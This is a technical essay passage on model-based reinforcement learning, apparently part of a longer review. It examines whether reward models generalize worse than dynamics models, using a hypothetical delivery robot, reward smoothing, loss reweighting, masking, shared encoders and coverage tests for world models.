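In tabular reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a separate table entry for each state-action pair, theorists usually regard rewards as easier to learn than transitions. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) assumes deterministic rewards in one chapter and calls this "often a mild assumption", since much of the difficulty comes from uncertainty about the transitions. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) treats the reward function as known and remarks that unknown, random rewards would pose "no real difficulty".

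The formulas in Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) show where this view comes from. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps error bounds for its estimates of the average reward $\hat r$ and the next-state distribution $\hat p$. For a pair of state and action that the agent has visited $N$ times, these are

$$|r - \hat r| \le \sqrt{\frac{7\log(2SAt/\delta)}{2N}}, \qquad \lVert p - \hat p \rVert_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{N}}$$

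$S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $t$ the current time step, and $\delta$ a parameter that sets how confident the bounds are. Ignoring the logarithms, the transition bound is $2\sqrt{S}$ times as wide as the reward bound, or about 45 times as wide for a building with 500 cells. Each visit yields one sample of the reward and one of the next state, but the average reward is a single unknown number, while the next-state distribution has $S-1$ unknowns. In their proof, the transition errors make the "dominating contribution" to the bound on regret, the reward the agent misses while it learns.

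The factor of 45 is a worst case. If the robot knows that a step can lead to only five cells, five replaces $S$ and the factor falls to about 4.5. The record averages 40 visits per pair, so few that both bounds exceed the largest possible error for any usual choice of $\delta$. The bounds show how the errors scale, but not how large they are in this building.

*Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two policies that earn their rewards in different states. To choose between them, an agent has to learn the reward in each state and how often each policy reaches that state. A measure of difficulty based only on the rewards therefore underestimates how much data the agent needs.

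However, Agarwal and colleagues show that a tabular agent can find a near-optimal policy with fewer samples than it would need to model all transitions accurately. Azar and colleagues get a better regret bound than UCRL2's by directly estimating the uncertainty of values, which are single numbers, rather than of next-state distributions, which have $S$ entries each. But the component gap scores the dynamics model on its own predictions, so errors that hardly affect the policy still count.

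The tabular results and the rare-events theorem are compatible because they address different questions. UCRL2's bounds compare reward and transition errors for a state-action pair that the agent has visited $N$ times. They don't cover generalization to other pairs, which a table doesn't provide. For example, R-MAX, another tabular algorithm, models any pair it hasn't visited often enough as leading back to the same state and earning the maximum reward. In a new room, both its reward and transition models would consist entirely of these defaults.

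A neural network can apply what it learns in one cell to other cells. Driving north moves the robot one cell north unless something is in the way, and because this rule holds throughout the building, thousands of transitions help the network learn it. A network that finds the rule needs to learn only a few things, whereas the table of transition probabilities has about 1.2 million unknowns. The reward table has just 2,500 unknowns, and a network can simplify that too, but it has only 200 deliveries from which to learn what deliveries have in common. Rewards can therefore be harder than dynamics for a network to learn, because it has fewer informative examples of the general rule, even though dynamics are harder to learn in a table, where they have more unknowns for the same number of visits.

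This suggests the component gap should depend on how regular the environment is. If every door in the building sticks in its own way, driving through the familiar rooms teaches the dynamics model little about the doors in a new room. If the robot also gets a simple, frequent reward, such as a point for every metre of progress, its dynamics predictions could well fail before its reward predictions.

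## Matching the amount of signal between reward and dynamics

To compare the delivery robot's two models fairly, an experimenter can give the reward model more signal or the dynamics model less. Researchers have worked much more on increasing the reward signal, because agents often fail at tasks with rare rewards. The robot's rate of 0.2% is plausible, since *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) reports positive rewards in less than 1% of recorded transitions in maze2d-large, a maze navigation dataset. Most of the work on increasing the reward signal measures how well the agent does its task, and none of it compares how much the accuracy of reward and dynamics predictions drops in unfamiliar situations.

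### Rewards that DreamerV3 missed

Lee and colleagues ran the closest existing test while developing DreamSmooth, their method for smoothing rewards over time. They used four tasks with rare, large rewards:

- In RoboDesk, a simulated arm has to complete three manipulation tasks in order.
- In Hand, a robotic hand turns a block to a series of orientations.
- In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them into a truck.
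- In Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements.

All the environments except Crafter also reward partial progress. In RoboDesk, these rewards are typically between 0 and 10 per step, and finishing a task earns 300.

DreamerV3's reward head missed many of the large rewards, and the agent tended to fail at the same steps. In RoboDesk, the reward head did not reliably detect completion of the second task, and the agent got stuck after the first. In Earthmoving, it did not detect successful dumping, and the agent often dropped the rocks beside the truck.

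Lee and colleagues suspect that the squared-error loss encourages such omissions. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 50. A model that predicts it at step 51 is off by 1 at both steps, for a total squared error of 2. A model that predicts no reward is off by 1 only at step 50, for a total of 1. If the images don't reveal exactly when a block touches a bin, predicting no reward is safer than guessing the step.

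This argument leaves out a third option, which is to spread the prediction. If the reward is equally likely to arrive at any of $k$ steps, a model can predict $1/k$ at each of them, and its squared error is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^2 + (k-1)\,\tfrac{1}{k^2} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{k}$$

Spreading the prediction always reduces squared error compared with predicting zero, but only by half when $k = 2$ and by a tenth when $k = 10$. Squared error therefore explains why a model wouldn't put its whole prediction on one exact step, but not why it would predict zero, unless the benefit of spreading is too small to affect training alongside everything else the network is learning.

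DreamerV3 predicts rewards by classification over bins instead of regression with squared error. Lee and colleagues compared this loss with squared and absolute error on RoboDesk, and reward prediction remained difficult with all three. Absolute error made the agent significantly worse. That makes sense because absolute error is minimized by predicting the median, which is zero at every step where a reward is less than 50% likely.

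### Oversampling, larger networks and smoothing

If the reward head fails because it is trained on too few rewards, training it on more of them should help. Lee and colleagues tested this on RoboDesk by sampling a sequence with a sparse reward half the time and sampling uniformly from the whole buffer otherwise. The agent learned faster than the standard DreamerV3, but more slowly than with smoothing. They concluded that data imbalance is only part of the problem.

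The test was weak, though, because it rebalanced sequences rather than steps. Even a batch made up entirely of 64-step sequences with one sparse reward each would have a sparse reward on only 1.6% of its steps. The effect on the delivery robot would be smaller still. If its 200 deliveries fall in 200 different episodes, a fifth of its episodes already contain one. Applying the same sampling rule to whole episodes would raise that share to 60%, but the share of steps with a delivery would rise only from 0.2% to 0.6%. Oversampling in an agent like DreamerV3 also gives the dynamics model more of the rewarded sequences, so it changes both sides of the comparison.

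Lee and colleagues enlarged the reward head from 4 layers of 768 units to 5 layers of 1,024 and then 6 layers of 1,280, but performance barely changed. The head evidently had enough capacity to represent the rewards it missed.

Smoothing helped most. Before storing an episode, DreamSmooth replaces each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_i f_i = 1$$

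The weights $f_i$ form the kernel. For example, a uniform kernel over 9 steps turns a single reward of 1 into nine rewards of 1/9. A prediction that is one step late then overlaps with most of the target, so the penalty is small. With Gaussian or uniform kernels, DreamerV3 did much better on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving. On Hand, smoothing also improved TD-MPC and MBPO, two other model-based agents.

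Lee and colleagues attribute these gains to better reward prediction, but smoothing also changes the rewards the critic learns from. If a kernel spreads a reward to earlier steps, more of Dreamer's 15-step rollouts include part of that reward, which could help the agent even if the original reward head had been accurate.

On Crafter, the smoothed reward head detected rewards more often for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. But the test favored the smoothed head, because a prediction counted as a detection if it exceeded half of the target at the exact step. For a reward of 1, ordinary DreamerV3 had to predict more than 0.5. A Gaussian kernel with the width used for Crafter lowers the peak of an isolated reward to about 0.13, so the smoothed head would only need to predict about 0.07. An unsmoothed model that spread its prediction over three steps would fail the same test.

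Despite the better detection rates, agents with Gaussian or uniform smoothing played Crafter worse than standard DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues suspected that the symmetric kernels caused this, because they put part of each reward before the event that earns it. They tested uniform kernels that spread rewards only forwards in time, in both directions, or only backwards. Spreading forwards worked best and spreading backwards worst, and the kernels that required the model to anticipate rewards produced more false positives. The delivery robot could have the same problem. If its reward labels start four steps before the parcel is handed over, the reward model may learn to reward approaching the counter, and a robot that drives up and turns away would receive some predicted reward.

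### Later tests of smoothing and dense targets

Results with smoothing have been mixed since then. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that smoothing helped in most environments once the agent was reasonably competent, but significantly hurt performance when applied from the start of training.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct follow-up in *SLOPE*. They added Gaussian smoothing to MoDem, an agent that starts from a few demonstrations, on robot-arm tasks that gave a reward only for success. Smoothing produced no significant gain, which they explain by saying that smoothing a rare signal only dilutes it. This suggests that smoothing depends on the agent already reaching the rewards fairly often. The result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because three of the four DreamSmooth tasks had progress rewards to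 lead the agent to the rare ones, and Li and colleagues used a different agent and a much wider kernel.

Li and colleagues instead trained the reward model on a dense target,

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. An older theorem guarantees that adding such a difference leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any fixed, bounded potential. Suppose $\Phi$ is the optimal value, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the robot is ten steps from a delivery that ends the episode. A step towards the counter then earns 0 and a step away from it earns about −0.018, so the reward model gets a useful target long before the delivery.

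The true optimal value is unknown, so their agent builds the potential from its own slowly updated value function. On the ManiSkill3 robot tasks, the full method succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 55% for MoDem and 0% for TD-MPC2 without demonstrations. Adding only the dense target to MoDem substantially improved its results on two of these tasks where it had done relatively poorly.

That is a good result for anyone building robots, but it would spoil a measurement of the component gap. The reward model's target now contains the value function's current estimate, so it has the same bootstrapping errors as a value target. Removing the difference in density this way would introduce a difference in noise.

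Li and colleagues also point out that even a perfectly accurate model of a sparse reward outputs zero almost everywhere. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead then has no difference in predicted reward to guide its choice. An agent can therefore fail at a sparse task without making any reward-prediction errors, so success rates can't replace a direct test of the reward model.

### Repeating information and adding it

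The main difference between these remedies is whether they tell the reward model anything that the record didn't already contain.

| Method | What changes in the robot's record | New information about rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | The same 200 deliveries appear more often | None |
| Reweighting | The same 200 deliveries count for more in the loss | None |
| Smoothing over 9 steps | Up to 1,800 non-zero labels from 200 deliveries | None |
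| Learned potential | A varied target at every step, partly from the value function | None from outside the record |
| Hand-designed dense reward | A varied target at every step | Yes, from the engineer |
| More deliveries | 2,000 deliveries instead of 200, for example | Yes, from the environment |

Smoothing adds no information, because anyone with the original rewards and the kernel can calculate every smoothed label. Treating the 1,800 smoothed labels as independent would wrongly give 0.13 bits per label and 13,000 bits in total, more than six times the original 2,080.

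Repetition can still help, because a network trained for a limited time doesn't learn everything it could from its data. *WMPO* (2025), a method for training robot policies inside a world model, balances successful and unsuccessful clips within every batch. If the robot's reward model trained on balanced batches, the 10 deliveries away from the red counter would make up 2.5% of its training examples instead of 0.01%. Training might then correct the red-counter rule. However, 95% of the deliveries in those batches would still be at the red counter, because balancing rewarded against unrewarded steps doesn't balance the rooms.

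Repetition can therefore help diagnose the cause of the gap. If oversampling closes most of the gap, the record already contained enough information and the network was failing to use it, whereas if only new deliveries close the gap, the information was missing. Under the assumptions of the rare-events theorem, copying events cannot make the estimates more precise, so an improvement from copying would suggest that training had stopped before reaching the best fit.

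A hand-designed dense reward is harder to interpret. If engineers reward the robot for every metre of progress towards a counter, its reward model gets plenty of signal but learns a different function. That function could generalize well because distance is easy to estimate in any room, which would show little about whether the robot can recognize a delivery. Collecting more real deliveries gives the cleanest matched comparison, but it is usually the most expensive option.

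### Whether weights last

Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, each of the robot's deliveries would count 499 times as much as an ordinary step, and deliveries would make up half of the total weight. With inverse-square-root weights, each delivery would count about 22 times as much as an ordinary step, and deliveries would make up 4% of the total.

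Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, applied the milder rule to a variant of DreamerV3. They grouped episodes by total reward and multiplied the reward and continuation losses for an episode in group $c$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{episodes in the buffer}}{\text{episodes in group } c}}$$

Wins were rare early in training and losses were rare later, and the weights adjust to both. Nguyen and Lee left the dynamics loss unchanged, as a matching experiment requires. But the rule groups whole episodes, so in the robot's case it would give a step in a successful episode only twice the weight of a step in an unsuccessful one. They also changed the replay buffer and the encoder, and they measured how well policies did in new games, so their results don't isolate the effect of the weights on reward prediction.

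In deep networks, the effect of such weights can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell images of cats from images of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network classified as dogs no longer depended clearly on its weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, similar to the 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random initialization.

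This probably happens because a large network can classify every training example correctly. For linear networks on data that a straight boundary can separate, theorists had already proved that long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each is weighted. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a fuller theoretical account of why the effect of weighting fades.

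Byrd and Lipton found two partial exceptions: L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals. Neither is a dependable fix. When *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on classes of unequal size, weighting made no difference even with L2 regularization. By contrast, Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class changed the final predictions, because it changes which examples the network has to fit.

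Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain the early benefit in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 to tell the rare ones apart. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that when common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about $\sqrt{R}$ times sooner. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of frequency remove this difference exactly. Training eventually reaches the same solution with or without re-weighting.

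For the robot, the effect of reweighting would therefore depend on when training stops. In their sparse-reward tasks, Lee and colleagues set DreamerV3 to replay each recorded step about 64 times on average. Some of the networks that Byrd and Lipton trained needed up to 200 passes over the data before the weights stopped affecting test accuracy, so weights might still matter in such an agent. An experimenter who uses weights should measure the gap at several points in training, since a gap that closes early and reopens later shows only that the weights changed the order of learning.

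### Masking dynamics targets

She can also leave the rewards alone and hide dynamics targets until both models have equally little to learn from. Let $m_t$ be 1 for a transition whose outcome the dynamics model may learn from and 0 otherwise. The masked loss is

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \frac{\sum_t m_t\,\lVert f(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1}\rVert^2}{\sum_t m_t}$$

Dividing the loss by the number of visible targets keeps it from shrinking when fewer targets are visible. The number of training updates should also stay the same, so that the model gets less information without also getting less training.

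How many transitions to hide depends on how signal is measured. If 5,000 of the robot's transitions involve a door, a collision or something similar, matching events means hiding all but 200 of them. The 95,000 routine transitions stay visible, just as the zero rewards stay in the reward model's training data. Matching bits instead means keeping about 900 randomly chosen transitions, which at 2.32 bits per target carry the same 2,080 bits as the reward labels. Only about 45 of those 900 would involve such an event.

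In *World Action Verifier* (2026), a dynamics model started with 200 randomly chosen transitions and received 100 more in each of three rounds. Random additions included too few of the rare interactions, and choosing transitions where two predictors disagreed gave a lower error with the same number of transitions. A random mask could therefore make the robot's dynamics model look worse than a mask that preserves 200 informative events. The fairest approach is to test both masks and report both results.

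To hide a door opening from an agent like DreamerV3, the experimenter has to mask both the image loss and the dynamics losses for the whole stretch of frames in which the open door is visible. Otherwise, the image loss would still train the encoder on pictures of open doors, and later frames would show that the door had opened.

Masking needs no new data. It also doesn't require inventing a denser reward, since the reward model still learns the original function. But it gives the matched gap only for scarce data.

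### Leaks through a shared encoder

In many agents the dynamics and reward models share an encoder, so their signals are not fully separable. If dense dynamics training teaches the encoder to represent parcels and counters, the reward head benefits without seeing any more deliveries. It then has more effective signal than the 200 deliveries alone provide.

*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied how the two kinds of training interact in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. The image loss adds up the errors on thousands of pixel values, while the reward loss covers a single number, so the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller. Multiplying the reward loss by 10 or 100 made the agent learn three robot-arm tasks much faster. Removing the image loss made learning worse and less consistent. The reward head needed what the encoder learned from images, but the image loss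 also made the encoder learn less of what mattered for the task.

One of the tasks was to pull up a lever. To rule out differences in experience, Ma and colleagues trained agents on the same fixed record of 250,000 steps. With the default weights, the model learned that the lever moves when the arm moves, so when the arm failed to lift the lever, it still predicted a rising lever, along with inaccurate rewards. With 100 times the reward weight, it predicted the outcome correctly. They also trained a small network to predict the true positions of the relevant objects from the model's internal state, and its error was lower when the reward loss had more weight.

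Reward training therefore improved the dynamics predictions too, so each kind of training affects the other's predictions. These experiments also separate the effect of a loss's size from the effect of rare rewards. On two dense-reward tasks from another benchmark, RLBench, rebalancing the losses still raised final performance by 28 and 50 percentage points. Rebalancing made little difference in Crafter and other environments with clean, simple images. Ma and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward loss is still about a hundred times smaller than its image loss in RLBench, so the imbalance remains in the newer agent.

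A shared encoder is more realistic, but every intervention on one model also affects the other. If an experimenter masks dynamics targets, the encoder gets worse, and the reward model's score may fall even though its labels haven't changed.

Separate encoders prevent this. In *WMPO*, the reward model has its own video encoder. *WoVR* (2026), a similar method, uses a separate classifier to judge success from the world model's generated images. But a reward model that has to learn visual features from 200 deliveries may fail in a new room because it cannot recognize a counter, a failure that has little to do with objectives. Using an already trained encoder brings in outside information. For its finer-grained rewards, *WoVR* starts from Qwen3-VL, an existing vision-language model whose training presumably included far more images than any robot's record.

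The best compromise is probably to train an encoder on images from other buildings, freeze it, and then train both models on top of it. Both models then get the same features, and neither can change them. Reweighting may also be more reliable with a frozen encoder. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weights when only a network's last layer is retrained and that layer is too small to fit every example. It also cites earlier evidence that weights affect small models more than large ones.

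However, a frozen encoder can still favor one model over the other. In *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), a driving agent trains on dense rewards, and its frozen world model then guides the internal representation of a second agent, whose policy trains only on sparse rewards. The second agent can therefore benefit from dense rewards it never receives. To avoid this, the encoder for the robot experiment should be trained on data without delivery rewards. Dynamics training could also give the encoder features that suit one model better. Nguyen and Lee removed the decoder that reconstructs observations (grids of symbols in their games) because they found that it hurt their policy's generalization.

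To measure how much dynamics training helps the reward model through the shared encoder, the experimenter can train two reward models on the same labels, one with the shared encoder and one with its own. If the first scores 55% in new rooms and the second scores 48%, dynamics training contributed 7 points. She should then report which score she used to calculate the gap between dynamics and reward generalization.

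### A placebo for the robot

Even after all this, the reward model may generalize worse than the dynamics model, and rarity may still be the reason. A placebo target would directly test whether it is. No experiment above includes one, so the design below is a proposal.

Some of the building's doors unlock when the robot holds its badge against a reader. Unlocking a door earns no reward. The experimenter adds a third model, the placebo predictor, which learns to predict whether a door will unlock at the current step. She makes the two targets as similar as she can:

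- The record contains 200 unlockings in 100,000 steps, or 0.2%, the same as for deliveries. If there were more, she removes the extra episodes.
- 190 of them happen at one reader with a blue frame and 10 at other readers, to copy the concentration of deliveries at the red counter.
- Both events depend on a similarly simple condition. One requires a parcel and a counter, the other a badge and a reader.
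- If the log misses 1% of deliveries, she deletes 1% of the unlocking labels.
- Both predictors have the same size, loss, weights and frozen encoder.

Unlocking the door should produce a log entry but no visible change in the recorded frames. If the door swung open, the dynamics model would have to predict it, and any encoder trained on the record would get extra training on the placebo. The same applies to deliveries, since the parcel visibly leaves the robot. Freezing the encoder removes most of this problem.

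Suppose the reward model's score falls by 40 points in new rooms and the dynamics model's by 5. If the placebo predictor's score falls by 38, properties that the placebo shares with the reward explain nearly all of the 35-point gap. If the placebo's score falls by only 10, some other property of deliveries must explain most of the gap. *PROWL* (2026) gives reason to expect a substantial fall in the placebo's score. It reports that video world models look realistic over short horizons but are unreliable on rare transitions that involve interactions, so rarity hurts predictions about the world too.

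A single placebo copies both rarity and concentration, so it cannot separate their effects. The experimenter can add a second placebo with 200 unlockings spread evenly over the readers, and a third with 5,000 unlockings, 95% of them at the blue reader. Concentration was the main problem if the second placebo generalizes well, and rarity was if the third does.

Nothing in a fixed record identifies which label is the reward. If the placebo matched the reward in every respect, the two predictors would therefore do equally well apart from chance, whatever the truth about objectives in general. Any difference between them must come from a property that the experimenter did not match, deliberately or otherwise, such as the complexity of the rule. This limits the placebo to helping find the property that makes objectives special, rather than testing the vague claim that they are. If the intended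 reward were "deliver the parcel to someone who wants it", no badge reader would match its complexity, which might be what Yudkowsky has in mind.

Rewards do differ from other events once the agent acts on its predictions. The robot will seek out deliveries, including situations that its reward model wrongly scores as deliveries, but it has no reason to seek out badge readers. A second version of the experiment would let the robot keep learning from its own experience and compare how the two predictors' errors change. If the errors start equal and then diverge, the robot's pursuit of reward caused the difference, not the original labels.

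Both versions need a fairly large test. With 500 test cases, a score of 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from sampling alone, and variation between training runs adds to that. A test of that size would easily detect a 30-point difference between the reward model and the placebo, but a 2-point difference would mean very little.

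## Testing dynamics models where their data are thin

In the delivery robot's hypothetical test, the dynamics model scored 90% in new rooms and the reward model 55%, but the two tests may not have been equally hard. The record contains only 10 deliveries away from the red counter but thousands of steps of ordinary driving, and driving in a new room is much the same. To find out whether dynamics models generalize well or are merely tested on easier cases, researchers have to test them on states and actions that their own training data cover poorly.

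### Marginal and joint coverage

Data have marginal coverage of a test situation if each factor in it, such as the robot's position, its speed or its action, takes a value that occurs somewhere in the data. They have joint coverage if those values also occur together. Write $\mathcal{Z}_k$ for the values of factor $k$ that occur in the data, $\mathcal{A}$ for the actions that occur, and $\mathcal{C}$ for the combinations that occur. The situations with marginal coverage form the set

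$$\mathcal{C}^\times = \mathcal{Z}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{Z}_K \times \mathcal{A}$$

and those that lie in $\mathcal{C}^\times$ but not in $\mathcal{C}$ have marginal coverage without joint coverage.

An agent that pursues a goal tends to leave many such holes in its data, because its choice of action depends on its state. The robot can take five actions in each of the building's 500 cells, which makes 2,500 state-action pairs. Suppose it always takes the best route to one counter, and so takes only one action in each cell. If it visits every cell and uses every action somewhere, marginal coverage is complete, but joint coverage is only 500 of the 2,500 pairs. Its 100,000 transitions contain an average of 200 examples of each of those 500 pairs and none of the other 2,000.

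### How a dynamics model can learn to ignore the action

A dynamics model trained on that record doesn't need the action at all, since the cell alone determines where the robot goes next. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, state the general problem. If $T^\star$ is the true dynamics and the policy $\pi$ is deterministic, the predictor

$$\hat T(s,a) = T^\star(s, \pi(s))$$

has zero training error, although it gives the same answer for every action. A planner that uses it to compare turning left with turning right gets the same prediction for both.

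If the policy chooses partly at random, the best predictor that ignores the action averages over the policy's choices:

$$T^\pi(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

A dynamics model that ignores the action predicts an average over the outcomes of the policy's actions. This average is a poor prediction where the policy's actions vary a lot, so training pushes the model to use the action there. Where the policy nearly always takes the same action, ignoring it adds almost no prediction error.

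Dense supervision doesn't help, because another million steps along the same routes would add none of the missing pairs. The dynamics model then has the same problem as a reward model that has only seen deliveries at a red counter.

### AnyGoal's coverage checks

AnyGoal, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how much this matters. Nam and colleagues train a model on demonstrations of one task and test it on other tasks in the same environment, with the same physics. The four training tasks are moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T), inserting a peg into a slot (Insert-Peg) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube). The benchmark has eight test variants, with 400 episodes each. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In the Push-T demonstrations, an agent far from the block usually moves towards it,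 so moving away is an unfamiliar combination of a familiar position and a familiar action.

Nam and colleagues first check that each variant has marginal coverage. They run three checks on every factor, or on small groups such as the two coordinates of a position:

1. **Range.** At least 99% of the test values must lie between the smallest and largest training values. They skip this check for angles, where 1° and 359° are neighbours.
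2. **Mahalanobis distance.** This is the distance from the training mean $\mu$, scaled by the spread of the training data: $d^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance. At least 95% of the test values must be closer than the 99th percentile of the training values.
3. **Kernel density.** Placing a small bump on each training value and adding up the bumps gives an estimate of how common each value is. At least 95% of the test values must have a density above the 1st percentile of the training values.

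The third check catches gaps that the other two miss. If the robot had only ever been at the two ends of a corridor, the middle would be within the range of visited positions and close to their mean, but the density of data there would be nearly zero.

All eight variants passed. Nam and colleagues then estimated joint overlap by combining the action, the agent's state and the objects' states into one vector, which has 4 numbers in TwoRoom and 33 in Insert-Peg. They fitted a kernel density to the training vectors, again set the threshold at the 1st percentile, and computed the share of test vectors above it. A low share means the variant consists largely of rare combinations.

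The joint check is less reliable than the others in high dimensions. Each training list adds a bump to the density at its own location, and in 33 dimensions, where points tend to be far apart, that bump can account for most of the density there. New episodes of the original task have no such bump, so they could fall below the threshold too. Experimenters who use this check should also run it on held-out episodes of the training task and use that score as the baseline.

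Marginal coverage also depends on what counts as a factor. In the variant Cube-Diagonal, the gripper holds the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces. The gripper's angle and the cube's angle each take familiar values, so the variant passes. The variant would probably have failed if the factors had included the angle between gripper and cube.

### Free space and contact

To rule out errors from an image encoder, Nam and colleagues trained three models on the simulator's true states, such as exact positions and angles. Two are transformers that receive the action in different ways, and the third is a small generative model. The planner looked for actions whose predicted outcome was close to a given goal state, so the tests involved no reward model. The table shows prediction error over five environment steps, scaled so that 1 equals the error on the training task. Planning success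 is averaged over the three models.

| Variant | Involves contact | Error relative to training task | Planning success, training task → variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom Route | No | 0.01 to 1.0 | 100% → 100% |
| Avoid-T | No | 1.2 to 1.3 | 91% → 100% |
| Avoid-Peg | No | 0.08 to 1.5 | 72% → 87% |
| Cube-Hop | No | 0.06 to 30 | 25% → 77% |
| Stack-T | Yes | 70 to 476 | 91% → 64% |
| Push-T Antigoal | Yes | 13 to 52 | 91% → 79% |
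| Extract-Peg | Yes | 3.6 to 54 | 72% → 20% |
| Cube-Diagonal | Yes | 0.6 to 1,026 | 25% → 16% |

The models mostly still worked in free space, where the agent doesn't have to handle an object. When the task required contact, planning always got worse, and prediction error often rose by one to three orders of magnitude. These models were trained on a full target at every step and didn't have to interpret images, so neither sparse supervision nor poor vision can explain their failures.

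Cube-Hop doesn't fit the pattern, because the error of the two transformers rose 14-fold and 30-fold even though the arm only moves between waypoints and doesn't handle the cube. Planning still improved, partly because moving an arm is easier than moving a cube. Nam and colleagues also point out that many action sequences reach a goal in free space, so a planner can succeed with a mediocre model.

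The large ratios need careful reading because they depend heavily on the starting error. On Insert-Peg, the three models had errors of 0.0035, 0.0094 and 0.054. Multiplying these by their ratios on Extract-Peg gives about 0.19 for all three, so the model whose error rose 54-fold ended up no worse than the one whose error rose 3.6-fold. The generative model's error didn't rise on Cube-Diagonal, but its error on the ordinary Cube task was already about as high as the better transformer's on Cube-Diagonal. A generalization drop is a difference between scores, so it is less sensitive than a ratio to tiny starting errors. However, errors in different units need a common scale to be compared.

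Image-based models had additional problems. Familiar factors can combine into an image unlike any in the training data, and the encoder may then encode it incorrectly. LeWorldModel learns its encoder and dynamics together. On Avoid-T, its planning success fell from 85% to 27%, although its prediction error rose only 1.4-fold. This is a good reason to test dynamics on true states as well as images before attributing a failure to the dynamics model.

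### Testing whether a model uses the action

A high error on unfamiliar combinations doesn't show that the model ignores actions, since it could be using them incorrectly. Nam and colleagues therefore took LeWorldModel, kept the state $s$ fixed, and replaced the recorded action $a$ with each action $a'$ from a fixed set $\mathcal{A}'$, usually nine actions spread over a grid. They measured how much the model's internal representation $\phi$ of its prediction changed:

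$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}'|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}'} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \rVert$$

Sensitivity was lower where the demonstrated actions varied little. In TwoRoom, the expert heads for the narrow passage between the rooms. In Push-T, it heads for the block when the block is far away, and in Cube, it mostly moves vertically when the gripper is low.

If a dynamics model's predictions change little when its input actions are replaced, the model may partly be predicting the expert's usual next step. But low sensitivity can also be correct. For example, a robot facing a corner ends up in nearly the same place whichever way it tries to drive. A stronger test would replace the same actions in the simulator and check whether the model's predictions change less than the true outcomes do.

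Training a model to retain information about actions had mixed results. Sensorimotor World Model has nearly the same architecture as LeWorldModel, but its training also requires that the action can be recovered from two consecutive states. Its success rate stayed at 85% on Avoid-T. On Stack-T, where the agent has to push the block into an unfamiliar pose, its success rate was 32%, compared with 46% for LeWorldModel.

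### Hallucination across 210 tasks

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied coverage on a larger scale. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. It records the true action and reward at every step. They trained a 350-million-parameter model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 of the tasks and kept 10 for testing transfer. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match what the environment would do, and they distinguish three kinds:

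- In perceptual hallucination, the tokenizer, which compresses and reconstructs images, gets the scene wrong before any prediction starts. It may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, a longer rollout reaches something impossible, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

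For the second kind, they shuffle the actions within a batch and divide the resulting prediction error by the error with the correct actions. If this ratio is below 1.1, they count the model as ignoring the actions. The ratio's advantage over AnyGoal's sensitivity score is that it measures whether the correct action makes the prediction more accurate, not only whether the prediction changes.

Hansen and Wang trace all three kinds to poor coverage, and their first remedy is "coverage-aware sampling". Each training task has 260 episodes, but episodes last from 25 to 1,000 steps, so drawing frames uniformly gives the longest tasks 40 times the weight of the shortest. They instead drew each task equally often. Despite its name, the method doesn't adjust for which states and actions are rare within a task. Like the oversampling of rewarded sequences that Lee and colleagues tested, it repeats existing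 data rather than adding any.

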